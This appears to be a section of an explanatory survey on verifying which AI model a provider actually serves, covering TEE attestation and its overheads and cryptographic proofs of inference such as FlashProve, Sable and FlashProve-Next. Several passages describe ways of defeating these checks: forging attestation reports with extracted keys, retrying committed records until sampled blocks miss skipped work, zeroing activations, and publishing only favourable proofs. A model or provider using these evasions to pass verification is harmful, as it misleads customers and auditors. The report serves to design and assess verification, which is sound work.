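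Even after these checks, an attestation covers only the machine that produced it. As Gloria Z points out, the owner of a server could start a second virtual machine with a different model, and neither machine could detect the other. Customers whose software checks every connection would still reach the attested machine, but others could receive answers from the second one. An auditor's successful check therefore does not protect customers who don't check for themselves.

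Inspection of this software has been patchy. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports only one professional audit of the software behind several TEE services, a 2025 review of a shared component called dstack. Volunteers do most of the checking, and four of their reviews, including Miller's own, missed a flaw that could have let the reseller Venice read answers it claimed to encrypt end to end.

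In November 2026, an attacker exploited flaws in software inside the TEEs of another provider, NEAR AI, and ran malicious code there. Volunteers had reported part of the weakness in August but had not found the steps the attacker used. The hardware worked as intended. An attestation report that covers only what a machine loaded at start-up would look the same before and after such an attack, even if the attacker had altered the model in memory.

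### How much speed attestation costs

Running a model in a TEE slows it down mainly because the CPU and GPU have to encrypt everything they exchange. The GPU's own calculations run at normal speed. Each instruction to start a calculation adds a small delay, which matters less for a large model because each calculation takes longer.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost for Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, using vLLM with an encrypted web connection.

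| Measure | Requests at once | With TEE | Without TEE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 99 | 117 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 943 | 971 | 3% |

The last row would matter most to a commercial provider, which serves many customers at once and charges by the token. The extra 3% cost is far smaller than what a provider could save by replacing a 405-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one.

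Biderman and colleagues tested models with 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters on a confidential H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. At batch sizes of 4 to 16, which they consider typical of chat services, the 3-billion-parameter model ran about 28.5% slower and the 8-billion-parameter model 4.6% slower. On average across batch sizes from 1 to 128, with 256 input tokens and 48 output tokens, the TEE reduced throughput by 22% for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest. Attestation also added two to six seconds at the start of each chat.

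The two groups got conflicting results for busy servers. Biderman and colleagues found that the overhead rose significantly at batch sizes of 32 and above, while Cai and colleagues found the smallest throughput loss with 64 simultaneous requests. Their software and workloads differed, so a provider can't safely predict its own slowdown from either study.

Neither study covers a model too large for one GPU. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation supports confidential computing across up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links between them. NVIDIA reports that inference with confidential computing reached up to 98% of normal performance. This figure is a best case from the company that sells the hardware, so independent tests of large models on several GPUs would be more persuasive.

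Some customers may not need a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that CPUs with built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic can sometimes run models in TEEs at lower cost than confidential H100s.

### Services built for privacy

Most companies that run models in TEEs want to prove that they can't read customers' data. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Apple, Google and Meta as having such systems in production.

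A privacy guarantee doesn't necessarily cover the weights. To show that prompts stay secret, a provider has to attest the software that handles them, because altered software could send them elsewhere. But the same software could protect prompts equally well while running a smaller model than the one advertised. Attestation rules out this swap only if the software also hashes the weights and lets customers compare the result.

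OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers on November 25, 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service keeps prompts and responses encrypted in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that OpenAI had not disclosed how the service works, who was testing it or when it would launch (*迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*). The company's announcements concern the secrecy of customers' data and do not address the identity of the model.

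Anthropic has published a white paper on confidential inference, according to Miller. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the product it announced in September 2026, has a different purpose and stores customers' data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and sends them alerts from automated monitoring, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026). Neither the white paper nor the product lets a customer check which weights produced an answer.

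No frontier developer appears to offer its customers attestation of a model's identity. If OpenAI's Private Inference already attests its serving software, OpenAI could add this fairly easily by hashing the weights and publishing the hash of each model version. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates and the question of whom to trust among the open challenges.

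In September 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each business customer a separate deployment. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish all of its serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't record or leak data. This is closer to what an auditor needs, because the same auditors could also look for altered logits and hidden prompts. A customer would still need a weight hash to confirm that the model hadn't changed.

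Smaller companies that host open-weight models are better placed to prove a model's identity, because customers can compute the correct hash themselves. Tinfoil runs each model on a dedicated confidential GPU. 0G (2026), which runs GLM-5 among other models, says it signs every response with a key generated inside the TEE. A customer could save a signed response and show it to a third party in a dispute, but the signature identifies the attested machine, so it proves which model answered only if the attestation includes the weights. These companies advertise their services mainly as private.

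Few people use such services so far. Miller estimates that providers that use TEEs process at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter handles each day. OpenRouter recently disconnected one of them, Phala, after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and found that someone had tried to use them. Attackers had entered through a system outside the TEE, and the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection.

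Developers of closed models have their own reason to adopt attestation, because it can protect their weights on other companies' servers. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Weight Custody Manifest, a standard released by the confidential computing company OPAQUE that keeps weights encrypted until a server proves it is running approved software. A developer could use the same evidence to show customers that a cloud company was serving its model. OPAQUE (2026) has also worked with AMD, Intel and others on TRACE, a common format for records of what software ran, so that customers would not need a different checking tool for each provider.

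### Physical access by the provider

TEEs were developed because customers worried that a cloud company, or someone who had broken into its systems, might read their data. In an audit, the provider itself is under suspicion, and a provider that owns its servers can physically open them.

In late 2025, researchers disclosed a hardware attack, TEE.fail. According to Imamura, someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment can use it to extract the keys with which current TEEs sign their reports. Anyone with such a key can forge reports about software that isn't running. A provider might therefore need to extract a key from only one of its own chips to make false claims about many servers.

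An uncompromised GPU wouldn't prevent this, because its report covers only its own hardware and firmware. The weight hash comes from software on the main processor, so a forged report from that processor would be enough to misrepresent the model.

Gloria Z explains that early designs for trusted hardware focused on software attacks. Locked cages and security cameras can deter a dishonest employee, but they offer little protection against a dishonest employer. Help Net Security notes that OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem of physical attacks and refers users to the research on them. A customer's software can verify that a signature is valid, but it can't detect whether the key that made it was stolen.

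One remedy is to have a neutral company host the machines. Imamura recommends this for TEEs that certify software, and suggests cloud companies because they tightly control access to their data centres. The same arrangement could work for serving a model if the cloud company has no stake in the result. That condition rules out many obvious candidates, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell access to language models.

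Customers may also have to trust the host for other reasons. Biderman and colleagues set out to build a system in which customers wouldn't have to trust the cloud company, but their demonstration did require trust in Azure because its confidential machines ran closed-source code that customers couldn't inspect.

Attestation can deter cheating even if a determined provider could defeat it. Without attestation, an engineer can substitute a model by changing a line in a configuration file, and the company can later call it a mistake. To cheat under attestation, the company would have to attack its own hardware and forge signatures, which would be hard to explain as an accident and would probably involve several employees. Attestation would also reveal many honest lapses, such as rerouting requests to a smaller model under heavy load.

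A public log of attestation reports would make forgery riskier. If a provider used one stolen key for all its traffic, the log could show a single chip apparently doing the work of thousands. The chip maker could then revoke the key, and customers' software would reject later reports that relied on it.

Customers can also combine attestation with the tests in earlier sections, because a forged report doesn't change the text that a substitute model writes. If an endpoint's reports show a constant weight hash but its near-ties between tokens suddenly break, an auditor has a reason to investigate. For an open-weight model, replaying the answers could provide stronger evidence.

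### Trust in the chip maker

Even with a neutral host, it is still necessary to trust the company that made the chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA create and certify the keys inside their processors. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has access to a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce a valid report about any software without having the chip. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that TEEs move trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer, and Biderman and colleagues say they trust NVIDIA and AMD.

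For an ordinary commercial audit, this is probably an improvement. A chip maker has little to gain from helping one provider pass off a cheaper model, and a scandal would damage its whole confidential-computing business. But large AI providers are among its most important customers, so it is not entirely impartial.

The argument is much weaker if governments use attestation to verify an AI treaty. A state could pressure a chip maker in its own country to forge reports, and Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable to rely only on manufacturers in one country. Requiring signatures from several manufacturers would spread the trust, but only if each one's hardware independently checked the weights and the serving software.

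Open hardware could eventually reduce this dependence. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some commercial products already use open designs. Outside experts can search these designs for flaws and backdoors. But manufacturing remains largely opaque, so a customer still can't easily confirm that the chip in a particular server matches the published design. Cryptographic proofs of inference need no trusted chip, but Gloria Z estimates that they slow a model by several orders of magnitude.

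## Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show that an answer came from a fixed set of weights without requiring a trusted chip, an auditor inside the provider or published probabilities. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and elsewhere. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples of how a customer might get the wrong model: a routing service could substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker could tamper with the output.

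The scheme has four steps.

1. The provider publishes a weight commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. A customer sends a prompt, and the provider returns an answer.
3. The provider computes a proof that the committed weights produce this answer from this prompt.
4. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. If the answer came from other weights, or someone changed it afterwards, the check fails.

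The commitment resembles the weight hash in an attestation report, but the customer doesn't need a chip maker's signature to know which weights the server used. The customer also doesn't need the weights themselves, which an auditor would need to replay an answer.

A proof of this kind should have three properties. Completeness means an honest provider can produce a proof that passes. Soundness means a provider making a false claim has practically no chance of producing one. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals only that the claim is true, so the weights stay secret. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) adds the practical requirement that checking the proof should take little work compared with the original calculation. Cryptographers call a proof that meets all these requirements a zkSNARK.

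### Why checking takes less work than computing

Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and there is a quick way to check a product without repeating it. Take the toy model from the discussion of subspaces, whose last layer $W$ turned three hidden vectors into three sets of logits. With the hidden vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $H$, the logits are $L=WH$. To check $L$, the customer draws a random vector $r$, say (3, 1, 2), and compares $W(Hr)$ with $Lr$:

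$$Hr=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1\\1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10\\6\end{pmatrix},\qquad W(Hr)=\begin{pmatrix}10\\6\\16\\4\end{pmatrix}=Lr$$

If the provider had reported C's logit for the second prompt as 2 instead of 1, the third entry of $Lr$ would be 17 and the check would fail. A dishonest provider could arrange for several errors to cancel out only if it knew $r$ in advance. For square matrices with 4,096 rows, the check takes about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than computing the product.

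This customer still needs $W$. To remove that need, the provider encodes the weights and intermediate results in a longer record, commits to the record, and opens only a few entries. The encoding usually treats the numbers as points on a polynomial curve and adds more points from the same curve. Two different curves of low degree can meet in only a few places, so changing a single weight changes most of the record. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system whose code doubles the record's length. Any two valid records then differ at more than half of their positions, so a check of 40 random positions would miss the difference less than once in a trillion times.

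The provider's software derives the random numbers by hashing the record it has just committed to. The provider therefore can't know them until the record is fixed, and the customer doesn't have to be online to choose them. For steps that aren't sums or products, such as softmax, the provider uses tables of precomputed values and proves that each value it used appears in the table.

### FlashProve's performance

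Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's mixture-of-experts model, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. A third party had compressed the weights to 4 bits. The figures below combine data from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

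| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 MB |
| Time to check a proof without a GPU | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one |
| Weight commitment | 39 minutes to compute, 6.5 MB to download |
| Requests that one commitment can cover | About 16 million |
| GPU time compared with ordinary prompt processing in vLLM | 70 to 95 times |

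FlashProve takes an average of about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. According to Infobae, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours with the same model. Solberg notes that FlashProve reaches this speed by proving 24 requests together. A full batch takes nearly four minutes, so customers would receive their proofs well after their answers.

The last row of the table compares proving with reading a prompt, which takes less GPU time per token than writing an answer. Proving a request with a long answer would therefore take a smaller multiple of the total GPU time needed to serve it. A provider that proved every request would still need far more GPUs for proofs than for answers.

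The limit of 16 million requests exists because each proof opens some entries of the committed record, and the randomness that hides the weights can cover only a limited number of openings. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches. A service that proved a billion requests a day would exhaust a commitment in about 24 minutes, less time than one GPU takes to compute the next. Customers would also need evidence that the old and new commitments fix the same weights, because the randomness makes the two commitments look unrelated.

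By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one generated token, which follows a window of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this made no measurable difference to the speed. That is plausible, because a model that processes a whole text at once computes logits at every position anyway.

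FlashProve would still miss some kinds of cheating. It doesn't check the stopping rule, so a provider that cut an answer short to save money could still produce a valid proof for the shorter answer. It also assumes greedy decoding. Many customers ask for randomly sampled answers, and FlashProve can't show that the provider sampled the tokens fairly.

FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, which some developers, including OpenAI, also keep secret. Anthropic warns that the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights, a problem this version does not address.

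The team used Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, to prove the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, which gave the same result on every test proof. But the formal guarantee doesn't cover the C++ verifier, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic won't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The team also hasn't formally verified the program that generates the proofs of inference. A bug there shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could expose the model's weights.

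### The integer model and the served model

A cryptographic proof requires a calculation with exactly one correct result. Floating-point inference can give different results for the same input because rounding depends on the batch and the hardware. FlashProve therefore converts the model to integer arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't affect the result. Its proof applies to this converted model, while providers normally serve the floating-point version.

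Solberg cites tests on Wikipedia text in which FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model had different top tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if the disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match at every position about once in 1,100 times.

Anthropic's researchers also scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference. Ticong reports that none matched the integer model's top token at every position. The researchers did not run the full cryptographic check, but a strict check would have rejected all 192. Ticong notes that the mismatch shows the two kinds of arithmetic are incompatible and is not evidence that anyone substituted another model.

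A provider could solve the problem by serving the integer model to customers, who would then get slightly different and possibly worse answers. Solberg's Sable also proves inference on an integer model. Its version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions and had 8.3% higher perplexity. The loss on practical tasks may be smaller, since the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test. The provider would also have to replace serving software that its engineers have tuned for floating-point arithmetic, and *IMMACULATE* describes integer-only inference as inefficient on modern GPUs.

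Alternatively, the verifier could accept tokens that are close to the integer model's first choice. FlashProve has an optional rule of this kind. A looser rule would pass more of the honest replies, but also more replies from a slightly cheaper model. In the replay experiments described earlier, faulty set-ups often still produced the right token more than 95% of the time. A rule loose enough to tolerate the difference between integer and floating-point arithmetic could easily miss light quantisation too.

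Mismatches can also leak private information. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that whether a provider can prove a floating-point answer depends on the model's hidden calculations. If some honest answers have no valid proof, an outsider who sends enough requests can learn something about the model by seeing which answers can't be proved.

### Sable and DeepProve

Solberg's system covers more of a reply than FlashProve does. A Sable proof checks every generated token, the stopping rule and random sampling. The sampling seed depends on a number the customer supplies, so the provider can't try different seeds until it gets an answer it likes. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens at once, compared with 1,024 for FlashProve.

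On one high-end NVIDIA GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Across the models and lengths that Solberg tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in Sable's own integer software. This ratio isn't directly comparable with FlashProve's, which is higher, because Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM.

Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. For now, it therefore suits open-weight models, whose weights nobody needs to hide. Its simpler commitment is an advantage there because it contains no secret randomness from the provider, so anyone can recompute it from the published weights and confirm that it commits the provider to the genuine model.

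*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) also proves every generated token, but with smaller models. The paper describes its system as the first to verify a whole answer efficiently, where earlier work covered a single token or particular parts of the calculation.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, 17 billion active) | 110 | 17 seconds |
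| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 19 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (at most 1.5 billion parameters) | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |

The speeds are only roughly comparable because the hardware and the lengths of text differ. DeepProve can split the work among several machines, which raised its speed to about 31 tokens per second. Sable's proofs are by far the largest of those with published sizes, at about 141 MB for 4,096 tokens. Few customers would download that much to check an answer of a few kilobytes, although a professional auditor might.

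### Proving a sample of requests

An auditor can avoid most of the extra computation by asking for only a few proofs. If a provider proved one request in 10,000, FlashProve's highest measured overhead would add less than 1% to its GPU time.

*IMMACULATE* (February 2026) relies on this. The auditor, posing as a customer, demands proofs only after receiving the answers, when it is too late for the provider to use a better model. The estimate of about 3,000 requests given earlier comes from

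$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.1\times0.01)}\approx 3{,}000$$

where 0.1 is the share of answers on which the provider cheats, 0.01 is the chance that a proof exposes a bad answer, and 0.05 is the chance that the provider escapes altogether. If every proof exposed a bad answer, 29 requests would be enough. At FlashProve's speed, 3,000 proofs of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about eight hours.

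The chance of exposure is set so low because *IMMACULATE* doesn't require an exact match. The provider commits to a full-precision version of the model but serves customers with ordinary floating-point software. While doing so, it records and commits to the logits behind each discrete choice, such as which token to select or, in a mixture-of-experts model, which sub-networks to use. For an audited request, the full-precision model must follow the same choices, so tiny rounding differences can't make the two calculations select different tokens or sub-networks. The provider then proves how far the recorded logits were from the full-precision ones, and the auditor looks for the large distances that quantisation and model substitution produce.

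The same check covers overbilling. A provider that hides its model's reasoning could charge for reasoning tokens that the model never produced. *IMMACULATE* treats these invented tokens as extra steps that the committed model wouldn't have taken, and therefore as a kind of model substitution.

The 3,000 figure assumes that the provider has a financial motive. *IMMACULATE* assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating on fewer would save little money. A provider that wants to influence particular answers has no such reason to cheat often. The hidden safeguards that Anthropic planned for Claude Fable 5 would have affected about 0.03% of traffic. If checking an affected request has a 1% chance of exposing the intervention, an auditor would need about a million proofs to detect interventions that rare.

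### Proving a sample of each calculation

FlashProve-Next, a November 2026 preprint by independent researcher Liang Song, proposes supplying a proof for any answer but checking only a random sample of the calculations behind it. Despite its name, it isn't Anthropic's successor to FlashProve.

The provider serves customers with its normal floating-point software and records the inputs and outputs of each block of calculation. Afterwards, it commits to the record and generates proofs for a sample of the blocks and token choices. For each sampled block, the proof shows that the output is within rounding distance of the correct result for the inputs the server used. Because every block starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next. Song measured 1.85 million blocks of matrix and expert calculations across five models, and the check wrongly rejected none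 of them.

If a share $s$ of the work is wrong and the proof samples $k$ blocks, at least one sample exposes the problem with probability $1-(1-s)^k$. By default, Song uses a threshold of $s=0.5$ and takes 105 samples from each of three pools:

$$1-(1-0.5)^{105}=1-2^{-105}\approx1-2.5\times10^{-32}$$

The chance of success per attempt must be this small because a dishonest provider can try many times. A hash of the provider's own record determines the samples, so changing one random value in the record changes the samples. The provider could keep discarding records until the samples missed every bad block. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts, which raises the chance of success in a pool to at most $2^{64}\times2^{-105}=2^{-41}$, or about one in two trillion.

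There is no such guarantee below the threshold. According to Song, a provider could skip just under half of the work in a pool, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. But the formula implies that one set of 105 samples would almost certainly catch a provider that skipped 49%. If the provider skipped only 10%, the samples would miss every bad block about once in 64,000 attempts, so a provider that could retry with little computation would soon find a record that passed. FlashProve and Sable avoid this gap because they prove every step of the integer model's calculation and their encoding spreads even one wrong number across the record.

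Song argues that most profitable cheating would make the share of wrong blocks well above the 50% threshold. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block of the answer wrong. Quantising all the matrix multiplications made 68% of the blocks wrong when Song counted each block separately, and all of them wrong under the scheme's stricter accounting, which also considers the blocks that feed into each block. A provider that mixed two models within an answer to stay below the threshold would have to keep both in memory and could save at most half the cost.

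A stricter threshold requires more samples, and the cost of proving grows almost in proportion.

| Threshold | Samples per pool | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 6.6 |

Two ways to save computation would go undetected at any of these thresholds. In long conversations, a provider could skip the model's attention to earlier tokens that barely affect the result, since this changes the output no more than ordinary rounding does. Song found that someone who knew exactly which tokens to ignore could save 34% to 55% of a 4-billion-parameter model's computation at contexts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more number from each attention calculation would reduce the saving to between 19% and 37%. A provider could also set the model's internal results for earlier text to zero partway through the network,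 so that later layers process only zeros and still pass the local checks. Song estimates that in an 80-layer model this could remove about 70% of the work on the prompt while only about 4% of the blocks counted as wrong. Song considers this method too exotic to justify a resource-intensive defence and hasn't measured how much it would damage the answers.

The commitment in FlashProve-Next covers the weights, system prompt, number format and sampling rule, so a provider couldn't change its hidden instructions undetected. But the first version excludes logprobs, which low-cost monitoring depends on. A customer with a valid proof would still have to trust the provider for any probabilities returned with the answer. Adding logprobs looks feasible, since the proof already recomputes logits for the token choices it samples.

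So far, the evidence comes mostly from small models. Proving an answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model took 450 seconds of GPU time in the newest version of the software, and Song hasn't yet proved that this version is zero-knowledge. The proof was about 8 MB, and an ordinary processor checked it in about ten milliseconds. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model was much faster but exposed the weights it sampled, so it doesn't show that the method can hide the weights of a large closed model.

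### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed model produced an answer, but not that the answer is correct or that the model is safe. If a developer trained a hidden bias into the weights before committing to them, every biased answer would have a valid proof. Like a weight hash, a proof also can't reveal that a developer has sold a small model under a large one's name from the start.

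A safety evaluator could publish the commitment of the model it tested, just as it could publish a weight hash. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this kind of check as a promising use of proofs. Like the customers, the evaluator would need proofs. Otherwise, the developer could give it a well-behaved model and attach another model's commitment to the report.

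Proofs would also be easy to use selectively. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* suggests that a software company could prove that a particular cybersecurity model had examined its code. But the company could prompt the model in 50 different ways and publish only the most favourable answer, with a valid proof. Readers would need to know the exact prompt and how many other prompts the company had tried.

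Anthropic suggests that proofs could also help governments verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development, and Infobae mentions regulators that allow companies to serve only approved models. A proof can show that an approved model produced a given answer, but not that the company has no unapproved model running on other machines, because the company would produce no proofs for that one.

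### Whether anyone uses these proofs

No major developer appears to give customers cryptographic proofs with their answers. Mint reports that Anthropic hasn't revealed any plan to use FlashProve in its products. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that no other laboratory currently plans to use it either. Anthropic describes the code in its repository as an unmaintained research artifact. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, and its 1,024-token limit rules out most long conversations.

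The start-up Attestable is trying to sell the technology. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that the company announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026 and published what it called alpha results from a single H100. Attestable claims speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second and a 16,000-token window, but it hasn't released its code. Its system also converts matrix multiplications to integer arithmetic.

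Developers have their own reason to pursue proofs of inference. An employee or intruder could alter a deployed model without the company or its customers knowing, and a failed proof would alert both.
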